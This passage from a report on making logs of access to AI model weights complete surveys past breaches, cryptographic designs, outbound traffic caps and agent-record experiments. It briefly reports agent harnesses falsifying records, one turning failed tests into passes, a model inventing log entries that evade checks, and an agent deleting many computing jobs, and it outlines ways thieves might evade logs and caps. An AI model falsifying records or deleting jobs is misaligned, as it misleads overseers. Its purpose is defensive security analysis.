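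In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this explanation because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought that the key had left the secure environment through an operational error and that the group had then obtained the key through an engineer's account. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer, and the Board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

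Storm-0558 is known to have been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If it took the key then, almost two years passed before anyone had reason to look for a record of the theft. Microsoft dated the start of the email intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

Integrity checks would have helped little here. If Microsoft had logged the theft and later deleted the entry on schedule, an old tree head could have shown that the log once had more entries, but not what they contained. If the theft had never been logged, the checks could not have revealed the omission.

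The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, using a mailbox access log that it had only because it paid for a premium service. Its staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, but they investigated the activity and contacted Microsoft the next day. The Board later recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logging at no extra charge.

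The log showed use of the key but not its theft. The group had to send its forged tokens to Microsoft's mail service, where its activity left records. A thief who runs stolen weights on private hardware sends nothing to the company they were stolen from, so there might never be a similar clue.

### What Snowden took

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), began downloading classified files in bulk in July 2012 and left for Hong Kong the following May. The House Intelligence Committee (2016) estimated that he stole 1.5 million documents. Keith Alexander, the agency's former director, said in an interview quoted in The Intercept (2014) that the NSA could count the documents Snowden had "touched" and might have downloaded, which came to more than a million. Alexander said the agency had no accurate way to count what Snowden took.

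The committee's declassified review, which Atkinson (2016) transcribed in *Congressional Snowden Report*, explains some of the reasons:

- The NSA's network logged everything that users did on ordinary desktop computers while connected to it, and an attempt to remove data would have set off an alert. Snowden used his desktop computer only to run a virtual one, a common setup at his workplace in Hawaii that "opened up a loophole". The declassified text leaves out the details.
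- His job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so his bulk copying within the network did not trigger any alerts. When a colleague asked why he was using so much storage, he said that he was downloading software updates.
- He persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details, so some of his activity would presumably have appeared in the logs under their names.

In December 2013, NDTV, relaying *The New York Times*, reported another reason: the Hawaii site where Snowden worked lacked up-to-date software for monitoring where employees went on the network. NPR (2013), summarising the same article, described the software as a system that would have notified supervisors. The press reports and the committee's review may both be right, because a network can log what people do without alerting anyone to it.

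Even an unaltered log of the files Snowden opened could not show which ones he took out of the building, so integrity checks would not have settled how much he took. The Defense Department responded by reviewing all 1.5 million documents as a precaution. An AI company whose log showed only that an engineer had read the weights would also have to plan for the possibility that the engineer had copied them, since a single copy would be enough to cause the damage.

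### The cases by cause

| Cause | Case | How long events went missing | Who found the gap | Would integrity checks have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Microsoft's lost security logs | 2 to 19 September 2024, and until 3 October for some services | Microsoft told its customers | Probably not |
| Fault | Records dropped under load | During stress tests | Zhao and colleagues | Only if the program had already signed the record |
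| Fault | Copilot's unnamed files | About a year or more, until August 2025 | Bargury, then Korman | No |
| Default setting | CloudTrail's data events | Until the customer turns them on | AWS documents the gap | No |
| Log retention setting, according to Microsoft | The stolen signing key | Unknown | Microsoft, while investigating the email intrusion | Probably not |
| Uncovered interface | AWS's iamadmin calls | At least March to October 2022 | Datadog | No |
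| Insider | Snowden's copying | July 2012 to May 2013 | NSA investigators, after he had left | No |

The causes can overlap. A dishonest employee could have used the Copilot fault to read files unnoticed, and an intruder could exploit a default setting the customer never changed.

A few selected cases can't show how often audit logs miss events or which cause is most common. Each of these gaps became public because somebody noticed and disclosed it. Datadog's researchers and Korman knew what they had just done and saw that the log did not show it. If nobody runs such a test, a gap can remain unknown for years, and a company that finds one may keep quiet, as Microsoft intended to do about Copilot. AWS and Microsoft also attract many security researchers, so their appearing often here doesn't mean that their logs are worse than others'.

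To estimate the true rate of missed events, researchers would need to count events independently of the log across a representative set of systems. Zhao and colleagues could calculate percentages because they knew how many records their tests had generated, but they chose tests that would push the programs to their limits. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often logs work as intended, because a theft that a log recorded properly would not be among them.

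## Releasing weights only after the access is recorded

In nearly all of those cases, people could reach the data whether or not the log recorded their access. An AI company can instead withhold usable weights until the log holds an entry for the request. The log's completeness then depends on these access controls, because the entries can't establish it.

### One checkpoint for every access

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet these requirements:

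- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time shows how hard it is to make every access pass through a checkpoint. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, so some accesses avoided the checkpoint. Treating the operating system as part of the checkpoint would have meant testing it completely, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for that. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from checking belongs to the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. Debugging and backup tools that can read an AI company's weights without going through the access-control program raise the same problem. The company can either remove their access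 or examine them as strictly as the program they bypass.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made checking every access a design principle, which they called "complete mediation". They stressed that it applies during startup, failure recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user may have since lost permission. Remembered permissions can also leave gaps in a log, because later accesses may not be recorded.

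Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted logging as a defence. Some people had suggested that a reliable record of a theft could replace stronger protection. This works for a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, because a thief has to damage the cabinet and the next user will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it rarely worked for computers, where a thief usually causes no physical damage and a clever one can undo any other traces. Merkle trees and witnesses now make it hard to remove a log entry unnoticed. To match the filing cabinet, the company also has to make it impossible to steal the weights without creating an entry, and encryption can help with that.

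### Keypad and the missing key

In 2011, Geambasu, John and colleagues, in *Keypad*, described a file system for laptops and USB sticks that people lose. It encrypts each file with a separate key and stores the keys on a remote key service. When a program opens a file, the following happens:

1. Keypad reads the file's identifier and sends it to the key service.
2. The service writes the identifier and the time to its log, in storage that survives a crash.
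3. The service sends back the key.
4. The laptop decrypts the file and erases the key soon afterwards.

A thief who takes out the disk and reads it with different software still needs the keys. So if a protected file has no log entry from shortly before the laptop vanished onwards, the owner can conclude, as they couldn't from an ordinary log, that nobody has used the laptop to read the file since.

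Keypad can keep a key in the laptop's memory for up to 100 seconds so that it doesn't have to contact the key service for every read. In one test, compiling a large program took 75,744 reads and writes, but only 486 of them involved the service. A thief who grabs a running laptop might extract the keys in memory, so the owner also has to treat as exposed every file whose key the laptop fetched in the 100 seconds before the loss. When one of the researchers used Keypad with these settings for 12 days, the laptop held an average of 38 keys at a time.

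A log entry also has to be accurate. A thief might ask for the key to a tax return while telling the service that the file is an unimportant download. To prevent this, after a user names or renames a file, Keypad encrypts the file's key using that name. The thief has to give the service the correct name, because a false one produces a key that doesn't work. An AI company could tie each key to a model's identifier in the same way, so that nobody could log a request for an old model and receive the key to the newest one. Encryption can't verify the reason somebody gives for a request, or control what they do with the weights later.

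Geambasu and colleagues assume that the key service is honest, which is reasonable when a laptop's owner chooses the service. An AI company that ran its own key service could release a key without recording the release.

### Larch and the divided secret

Larch applies the principle to logins, and neither the user's device nor the log service can log in alone. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why a complete login history matters. After a break-in at a supplier, the login company Okta feared that the attacker had reached 366 organisations, and it took three months to establish that the true number was two.

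Larch splits each login secret into two random-looking shares, one held by the user's device and the other by the log service. If the secret is 42, the device might hold 77 and the service 65, which add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Either share alone could belong to any secret from 0 to 99. Real secrets are much longer, and the two sides work out the login credential together without showing each other their shares. The device gets the credential only if the service gets a properly formed record of which website the credential is for. The device encrypts the record, so the service can't read the website's name, but it can check that the user will be able to read it.

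How much this guarantees depends on what the device receives. With FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys and many security keys, the device and the log service must compute a new signature together for each login, so every login leaves a record. With a password, the device receives the password itself. An attacker who controls the device can save the password and reuse it without the log service, so larch guarantees a record of only the first login. An attacker who steals the password from the website can avoid the log entirely. Dauterman and colleagues argue that after a break-in, users mainly want to know whether the attacker entered an account at all, which a single record is enough to show.

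The decryption key for model weights is like a password, because anyone who keeps it never has to request it again. One log entry would also be enough to warn an AI company, but the company would find it harder than larch's users do to recognise a suspicious entry, because it routinely releases the key for legitimate reasons.

### A device that asks for an inclusion proof

If a person has an encrypted file and its key, nobody else can tell whether they have decrypted the file. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) therefore proposes keeping the key in a hardware device that never releases it. The device stores the latest tree head it has seen from a Merkle-tree log. To decrypt a file, the operator adds the request to the log and gives the device the request, the new tree head, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof from the stored tree head to the new one. If both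 proofs are valid, the device decrypts the file and stores the new tree head.

As long as the weights stay encrypted, such a device serves as the relying party that a log of weight access would otherwise lack. It also partly meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small, because checking the proofs takes only some hashing and a few comparisons.

The operator could still keep one log for the device and show another to everyone else. Ryan proposes letting outsiders send the device a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date together with that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The device signs this value along with its stored tree head, and the outsiders check that the tree head fits the log they have seen. If the operator stops them from querying the device, they should assume the agreement has broken down. A company could also have the device reject any tree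 head without enough cosignatures from witnesses.

All of this depends on the device's manufacturer. Ryan suggests a coalition of companies from several countries, each with a reputation to protect.

A company could avoid special hardware by dividing the key among several people, who would have to cooperate to decrypt anything. But Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) point out that these people can also cooperate secretly. They can use multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several people's secrets without revealing them, to decrypt whatever they like and leave no evidence. Chiang and colleagues propose a kind of encryption that forces the key holders to produce an incriminating proof each time they decrypt.

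### The same steps for a weight store

An AI company could combine these ideas as follows:

1. When training ends, a program encrypts the weights with a random key, locks that key so that only the device can unlock it, and deletes the unencrypted file.
2. An inference server that needs the weights sends a request naming the model, the server and the person or program responsible.
3. The log operator adds the request to the tree and collects cosignatures on the new tree head.
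4. The device checks the proofs and the cosignatures.
5. The device unlocks the key and encrypts it again, so that only that server can read it.
6. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

An encrypted copy of the weights from a backup, a snapshot or a removed disk is now useless without the device, so many unrecorded routes to the weights no longer matter, even though the company has not added logging to any of them.

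Suppose this system had been in place on the Tuesday. If the eighth copy came from the storage server or a backup, either the log would have an eighth entry or the thief would have an encrypted file they couldn't use. Zhao's argument depended on the possibility that different events that day could have left the same log, and the device rules that out in this case. But if an engineer copied the decrypted weights from the testing team's server, the log would still have seven entries.

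The log would record every release of the key, but not necessarily every copy. An auditor can accept that it records every release after checking a small device and how the company created the key, but would need to inspect every machine that receives the key to accept that it also records every copy.

### Testing whether the order holds

A program that writes each record before it acts should never lose one, but databases crash and disks fill up. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured what happens when they do. The software, Oathpost, decides whether an AI agent may take an action such as issuing a refund. It saves each decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error.

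Shaw tested Oathpost in 70 runs, sending it 30 requests a second for 75 seconds in each. In 65 of the runs, Shaw caused a fault partway through, testing 13 kinds of fault five times each. These included crashes, frozen programs, broken network connections and full storage. The other five runs had no fault, for comparison. A separate program recorded every answer the clients received and compared that record with the chain. The table shows some of the results.

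| Condition | Decisions returned | Requests refused | No answer | Returned decisions missing from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database crashes | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 |
| Network delays the database by 250 ms each way | 8,528 | 2,508 | 103 | 0 |
| Storage for the chain fills up | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 |
| Oathpost itself crashes three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 0 |
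| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 0 |

With ordinary logging, full storage can cost a company its records. Here it cost refused requests instead, and the agents knew about every one.

Shaw also ran a control, in which the database reported each decision as saved slightly before writing it to disk. Over five crashes, Oathpost lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run. All five chains still passed verification, as truncated chains do. The control shows that the checking program can detect a loss, which makes the zeros in the table more convincing. It also shows that writing the record first is not enough if the record is still only in memory. A key service with the same database setting could release a key, crash, and restart with no trace of the request.

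The result is encouraging, but Shaw tested each fault only five times on one laptop, and wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The faults stopped individual programs but never cut the laptop's power. Shaw also assumed that the operator was honest and that every action went through Oathpost, so the experiment does not test complete mediation.

#### Decisions that nobody carried out

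The faults did cause errors in the opposite direction. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and one for a request that it had refused. Another 4,548 answers, or 3.6% of all decisions, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's standard client would have given up. The chain therefore lists decisions, and some of the actions they permitted may never have happened.

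A log of weight access could also contain entries for keys that never arrived, because a server might crash after the device logs its request but before it receives the key. The company could require each server to confirm in a second entry that it has loaded the weights. If that entry is missing, an investigator should still assume that the server received the key, because a thief would have good reason to withhold the confirmation.

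#### What it costs

At low load, Oathpost's server took 28.6 milliseconds to handle each decision, of which 12.9 milliseconds, or about 45%, went to adding the decision to the chain. Only about 2.5 of those 12.9 milliseconds were spent waiting for the disk. Most of the rest was probably spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the entry.

Each customer's decisions must join that customer's chain one at a time, which limits the speed. Across five repetitions, Oathpost could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of them within half a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9. When the system was at its limit, four customers with separate chains together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer.

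A rate of 58.5 requests a second, or about five million a day, is plenty for a weight store because servers request the key only when they load a model, though it might be too slow for an organisation with thousands of busy agents. Even when Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each database exchange, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second, or more than 90,000 a day. Collecting cosignatures from outside witnesses would add a delay, but a large model already takes a while to load.

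### When the log is down

A company that requires a record before each release can't release the key while the log is unavailable. This design is called fail-closed. A fail-open system allows access anyway and tries to make up for the missing record later.

When a client gets no answer from Oathpost, it refuses the action if it is set to fail closed. If it is set to fail open, it performs the action and saves a marker on its own disk recording that it received no decision. Shaw tested both settings over 17,810 calls, some of them during crashes. The fail-closed clients refused 364 calls and never acted without a recorded permission. The fail-open clients performed 168 calls without receiving a decision and left a marker for each. Oathpost had also recorded decisions for 65 of these, so an auditor could count them twice. Clients fail open unless the customer asks for the stricter setting.

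The markers are useful in an accidental outage, but an intruder who has taken over the client can delete its markers or prevent it from writing them. If a weight store released weights while the log was unavailable, the intruder could disable the log first and then take the weights.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave another reason to refuse access by default. A fault in such a system will usually turn away an authorized user, who will complain, whereas a fault in a system that allows access by default may let in the wrong person without anyone noticing. Microsoft's services kept running through the log failure of September 2024, so customers had no outage to alert them to it.

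Companies fail open because they don't want a logging fault to stop their business. Shaw cites a gateway for language models that was designed to keep working when its monitoring failed. Its first version silently lost data in real use. For very sensitive files, Geambasu and colleagues argue that users would rather lose access temporarily than risk an unrecorded disclosure. They had medical and tax records in mind, and a company with millions of paying customers might decide differently.

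Blocking access while the log is down is less disruptive for weights than for agents' actions, because inference servers that are already running have the weights in memory and can keep answering prompts. The outage stops only new or restarted servers from loading a model. The danger is a power cut that restarts thousands of servers at once, especially if the log depends on the same building and goes down too.

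A company can lower this risk by using several log services, as larch allows. If it has three and the device requires proof from any two, one can fail without stopping a release. Every release is recorded in at least two logs, so an auditor who can read any two will find it in at least one.

Some companies will also want an emergency key. If one person can use it without a record, the log may miss releases, however rarely the key is used. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or dishonest person can compromise what they protect. The company could give the two halves of its emergency key to different organisations, each of which would record every use of its half. This would make misuse harder, but the two organisations could still collude.

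### Where the guarantee stops

The device can record only uses of its own copy of the key. If an engineer copied the key before the company loaded it into the device, or the company kept a spare for recovery, someone could use that copy to decrypt the weights without creating a log entry. Someone could also read an unencrypted checkpoint without creating an entry, because it needs no key. Keypad has a similar weakness, because its owner can exclude folders from protection, and a sensitive file saved in one by mistake can be read without a record.

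Even with only one key and no stray copies, the guarantee ends when the server decrypts the weights. Geambasu and colleagues say that Keypad does not protect decrypted data in programs' memory. CleanOS, a mobile operating system from Columbia University, reduces this exposure by re-encrypting sensitive data in memory after it has gone unused for a while. That could help on a server that rarely runs its model, but a busy inference server uses its weights constantly, so they would stay decrypted.

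In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described control over information after its release as "putting strings on information", and they found only a few incomplete attempts at it. Confidential computing is a modern attempt, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine so that an administrator or a hypervisor on the same computer can't read it. The processor also signs an attestation of the software inside. In the weight store, the device would check this attestation before step 5 and release the key only to a server running approved software. That software would answer prompts but have no command for exporting the weights.

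The engineer who made the eighth copy from the testing team's server would then have found only encrypted memory there. But the approved software becomes part of the checkpoint, and software for running large models is far bigger than a device that checks hashes. A flaw in the approved software could leak the weights even after their release was logged correctly. Researchers who need to look inside the model can't do their work through prompts alone, so the company would have to approve software that shows them more.

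#### Physical attacks on protected memory

In 2025, several academic research groups published attacks on the confidential computing features of widely used server processors. They placed a small, inexpensive circuit between the processor and its memory chips to observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between them. These processors produce the same encrypted result each time the same data is written to the same address. The researchers used these repetitions to learn about the data, and in some attacks they recovered the secret keys that sign attestations.

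An attacker needs physical access to the machine to install the circuit, which rules out most remote intruders. A data-centre employee, a supplier or a government with control of the building could do it. With a stolen signing key, the attacker could make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one and ask for the weights. The device would log the request, check the attestation and release the key to the weights, leaving a complete log whose newest entry describes a protected server that does not exist.

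Software updates can block some versions of these attacks, but removing the underlying weakness requires processors that encrypt the same data differently each time and detect when someone substitutes old data. Those protections slow memory down.

A company that uses confidential computing for its weights therefore still needs guards, locked racks and regular inspections. Anderson likewise assumed physical security for the reference monitor. The company can also have the device check each attestation against a list of the processors the company has installed. An attacker would then need a signing key from one of those processors rather than from a machine bought elsewhere.

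## Finding missing entries with a second, independent record

A log that records every release of the key still misses copies that people make from a server's memory or an unencrypted file. To find those copies, the company needs a second record of the same events, made by a component that the log's writer does not control.

### Comparing the records in both directions

Suppose a piece of network equipment, run by a different organisation, had listed every large transfer from the storage server on the Tuesday. An auditor could match each transfer with a log entry by time, destination and size. This is called reconciliation, and it can turn up two kinds of mismatch:

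- A transfer on the network list but not in the log is an omission, like the eighth copy.
- An entry in the log with no matching transfer is a fabrication, unless the network equipment missed the transfer.

Zhao points out that comparing in both directions tests occurrence and completeness together.

Comparing totals is quicker but less reliable. If the log left out the eighth copy and also listed one that never took place, both records would contain eight events. The auditor would have to match them one by one to find the two entries that have no counterpart.

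Entries are easier to match when both records use the same identifier for each event. In Zhao's email example, the firm should put an identifier on every message the agent sends, and the mail gateway should record which program sent it. The gateway's log could then show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email.

Zhao wants standards bodies to have each organisation name a second writer for every class of important action and routinely compare the two records. The second writer should keep only the details needed for the comparison, because a duplicate record of sensitive activity is a risk.

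### An experiment with AI agents

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this method finds missing entries in the records of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the tools the model requests and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the record, so anyone investigating a mistake has only the harness's version of what happened.

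The team examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no append-only log. The other three kept one, but the framework itself wrote it.

Dai and colleagues built a ledger outside the harness. One part records every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. Another part records each program that starts on the machine and each file that changes. A harness can't do its job without calling the model and acting on the machine, so it can't easily avoid either part. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record and looks for items that appear in only one of them.

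In one test, the team gave a harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification every time because the harness computed the hashes from the false records, but the ledger exposed all 28 false records.

For a harder test, the team fixed its comparison rules before starting 84 new runs driven by a model from another company. The team then copied 66 of the resulting records and made one change in each copy.

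| Change to the record | Altered copies | Exposed by the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 30 | 29 |
| Something invented | 19 | 19 |
| Something reworded | 17 | 16 |
| All changes | 66 | 64 |

The program raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and those omissions were real, although nobody had planted them and the records looked complete. The omissions came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts the model for a single request, and records neither the model's message nor its own rejection.

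Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, one AI model flagged 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the alterations, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the alterations.

#### How far to trust the result

The absence of false alarms is partly due to exceptions that the team had refined on an earlier set of records. On that set, the ledger exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the team had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic doesn't contain it. After the team added more exceptions, only one false alarm remained. A company that starts comparing its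 access log with a new meter should likewise expect to spend time working out which mismatches are harmless.

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model their rules and the ledger, and asked it to invent entries that the comparison would miss. It found one way, which was to repeat a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The program checked only that the ledger contained the sentence, so it accepted all 35 repeats. A stricter version matched each ledger item to at most one item in the record, and it caught all 50 of the model's attempts in the next round. An auditor of weight access needs the same rule. Otherwise, the auditor could accept two log entries on the basis of one real transfer.

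Another harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic contained the false results too. A second record can repeat a falsehood in this way if the log's writer controls what reaches it. The other part of the ledger had recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had one.

The method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To test this, the team compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched exactly. An AI company that stores its weights on its own machines has no outside provider with copies to check. An outsider who distrusts the log has little reason to trust the meter unless another organisation runs the meter or holds a copy of its readings.

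### Meters that could serve for weights

The weights of a large model take up so much space that a device can detect them moving even if it can't read them. Several kinds of meter could provide a second record.

| Meter | What it counts | Unlogged copies it could reveal | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage meter | Bytes that the storage system sends | Reads of the stored file | Copies from a server's memory or a removed disk |
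| Key-service counter | Releases of the decryption key | Reads for which someone had to request the key | Copies decrypted with a key that someone kept |
| Network tap | Traffic on the cables between machines | Transfers between machines, including copies from memory | Copies on a cable without a tap, or on a disk |
| Outbound-traffic meter | Bytes that leave the secure network | Transfers to the outside | Copies that stay inside or leave on a disk |

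The second record has to be separate from the log. If the company compiles its access log from the key service's records, the key service's count will match the log even when both are wrong.

#### Forty reads and 41 terabytes

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (TB), and the access log lists 40 reads of the whole file in a week. The storage system should have sent 40 TB. If its meter shows 41 TB, somebody probably made a copy that is not in the log.

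The difference is only 2.5%, so a meter error of 3%, or 1.2 TB, could hide the copy. A server that lost its connection halfway through a read and started over would add half a terabyte without making a second copy. Other files on the same storage system would have to be counted separately.

The auditor can reduce these problems by comparing shorter periods. In an hour with one logged read, an extra copy would double the total from 1 TB to 2 TB. With readings for each destination, the auditor could also see which machine received the extra terabyte.

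Suppose an engineer copies the weights from the memory of a server that read them legitimately. The log lists 40 reads and the meter shows 40 TB. The two records agree, and both are correct about the storage system, but neither includes the engineer's copy. A network tap might reveal the copy if the engineer sent it to another machine, and the outbound-traffic meter might also reveal it if it left the company over the network.

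#### Slowing the transfer down

A company can also cap the rate at which data leaves the secure network. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so at 10 megabits a second the transfer would take:

```
8,000,000,000,000 bits / 10,000,000 bits per second
    = 800,000 seconds
    = about 9.3 days
```

At 10 gigabits a second it would take less than 14 minutes. The cap gives the company about nine days to notice the traffic and cut it off, though the log would still be missing the entry.

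A thief who shrank the weights to a quarter of their original size by rounding them could finish in about 2.3 days. The cap also has to apply to all outbound connections combined, because a thief with ten separately capped connections could finish ten times as fast.

A patient thief might instead use only a tenth of the permitted rate to avoid attention. The full transfer would then take about 93 days. A meter that detected only sudden peaks could miss it, so the company would also need to add up the traffic to each destination over weeks or months.

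The model's own output is the hardest traffic to cap. A limit of 10 megabits a second allows 108 gigabytes a day. If an answer averages five kilobytes, that is about 22 million answers, which may be too few for a popular service. The company could set a low cap for research machines and a higher one for those that answer customers, but a thief could then try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers. Taking up most of the connection would slow the service for real customers, and somebody would probably notice, so a careful thief would be limited more by the spare capacity than by the cap.

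#### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has described limits of this kind without giving the rate. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold its model weights, and described them as more experimental than its other new security measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. Its security software can also block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth.

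Setting the limits forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems. That knowledge also helps with completeness, since a company can meter only the connections it knows about. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

The same report describes a process in which an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. If a separate system stored the approvals, an auditor could compare them with the access log. An approval with no log entry might mean that the employee never used it, or that the log missed the access. An intruder who bypassed the approval system would appear in neither the approvals nor the log.

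*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about the company's 186-page report, says the outbound limits were still in place in the summer of 2026. They are one of the ten controls Anthropic lists for protecting model weights. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the outbound limits have known gaps. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop either.

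### Estimating what neither record caught

If the log and the meter each miss some events, comparing them shows which events appear in only one of them. Statisticians can also use the overlap to estimate how many events both missed, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals that they can't catch all at once, and public health researchers use it to count hidden groups of people.

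Suppose the access log has 90 events and the second record has 80, and 72 events appear in both. The log therefore caught 72 of the 80 events in the second record, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all events, its 90 entries are 90% of the total:

```
estimated total = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100
```

Together, the records contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different events, so the estimate is that two are missing from both.

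The calculation assumes that missing one record doesn't make an event more likely to miss the other. Accidental faults in unrelated systems may satisfy this assumption, but deliberate evasion by thieves doesn't. Suppose five thefts also took place by a route that avoids both records. The true total is now 105, but the lists still have 90 and 80 events, with 72 in common, so the estimate is still 100. It would be the same with 50 or 500 such thefts.

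#### Theodoro's test

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents by replaying recorded sessions in which they had handled customer and order requests. A program that the estimator could not see kept the true count of actions. The estimator had three incomplete records to work from:

- a log of the agent's own reports of its actions
- an access log from the systems that received them
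- a record of the end state, meaning what had changed in the data and which messages had gone out by the end of the run

Partway through each run, Theodoro shut down the two programs that relay the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Actions taken during the outage could be missing from both logs. The outage did not affect the end-state record, but that record could not include changes that the agent later overwrote or undid. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from all three records.

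For each run, the method estimated the number of actions and gave a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true count about 95% of the time. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). The estimate was typically off by about four actions in a run of more than 300, while a count of the actions that appeared in at least one record was typically 22 short.

Theodoro planned 300 runs of this kind but excluded 23 before the analysis. Most of those had timing faults from around when the laptop running the tests was asleep or low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, too few under the study's own rules to show that it meets the 90% target. When Theodoro later scored the 20 excluded runs that had full records, the interval was right in 19, so the exclusions probably don't explain the good result.

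Without the end-state record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. The same outage had removed the same actions from both logs, so they agreed closely and appeared almost complete. An AI company would be falsely reassured in the same way if it compared an access log and a key-service log that both pass through the same relay.

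#### When the estimate fails

Theodoro also simulated particular kinds of record failure and compared the estimate with a sequence counter at the gateway, which numbers each action it handles. The table shows the share of trials in which each method's 95% interval contained the true count.

| Simulated problem | Estimate from three records | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| Records lose entries one at a time, at random | 0.952 | 0.944 |
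| Records lose 20% more of the actions that the end state can't show | 0.187 (0.254 in a repeat) | 0.952 |
| Records lose 12 actions in a row | 0.574 | 0.000 |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 0.926 | 0.002 |

The estimate did worst when some kinds of action were more likely to be lost than others. More than 80% of its intervals were then wrong, but they were hardly wider than usual, so a user would have had no warning. When actions were lost in a row, a wider interval fixed the problem, and Theodoro used one in the live test.

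The counter gave narrower intervals than the estimate when losses were random, and it also worked well when losses depended on the action. But actions that bypassed the gateway never received a number, and when only one action in 20 did so, the counter's interval was almost always wrong. The estimate remained reliable because the other records could still show those actions. If the actions had bypassed every record, like the five thefts, the estimate would have failed too.

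Theodoro gives six conditions for relying on the estimate. None can be checked from the result, so someone has to review how the system is built. The right-hand column shows how they apply to weights.

| Condition | For a log of access to weights |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action, since its last number would give the total directly | A device that numbers each release of the key makes an estimate unnecessary for those releases |
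| Entries for the same action can be matched exactly | Each read needs an identifier that appears in every record |
| At least two logs list each action separately on every route, and don't lose whole batches | Copies from a server's memory may be in no log |
| One record is of a different kind from the others | The company could search its machines for copies of the weights |
| That record shows the actions the logs lost as often as it shows the rest | A thief's copy is probably missing from the search as well as from the logs |
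| The interval allows for losing many actions together | One outage could remove every read from a busy hour |

Matching needs particular care. The interval contained the true count in fewer than 10% of trials when 5% of the entries in all three records were duplicates, and in no trials when 5% were forgeries.

Comparing the log with the end state is least reliable for finding copies of a model's weights. An agent that changes an order or sends a message leaves an effect behind, so people can find the action even if the log omits it. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered one unlogged action from its effect. An employee whose AI use was not being recorded gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Copying the weights removes nothing, and the copy may be on a machine that the company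 can't search.

Nobody tried to hide anything in Theodoro's live test. The method could help an AI company estimate how many ordinary reads an unreliable logging system has failed to record, but a low estimate is not evidence that nobody has stolen its model weights.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

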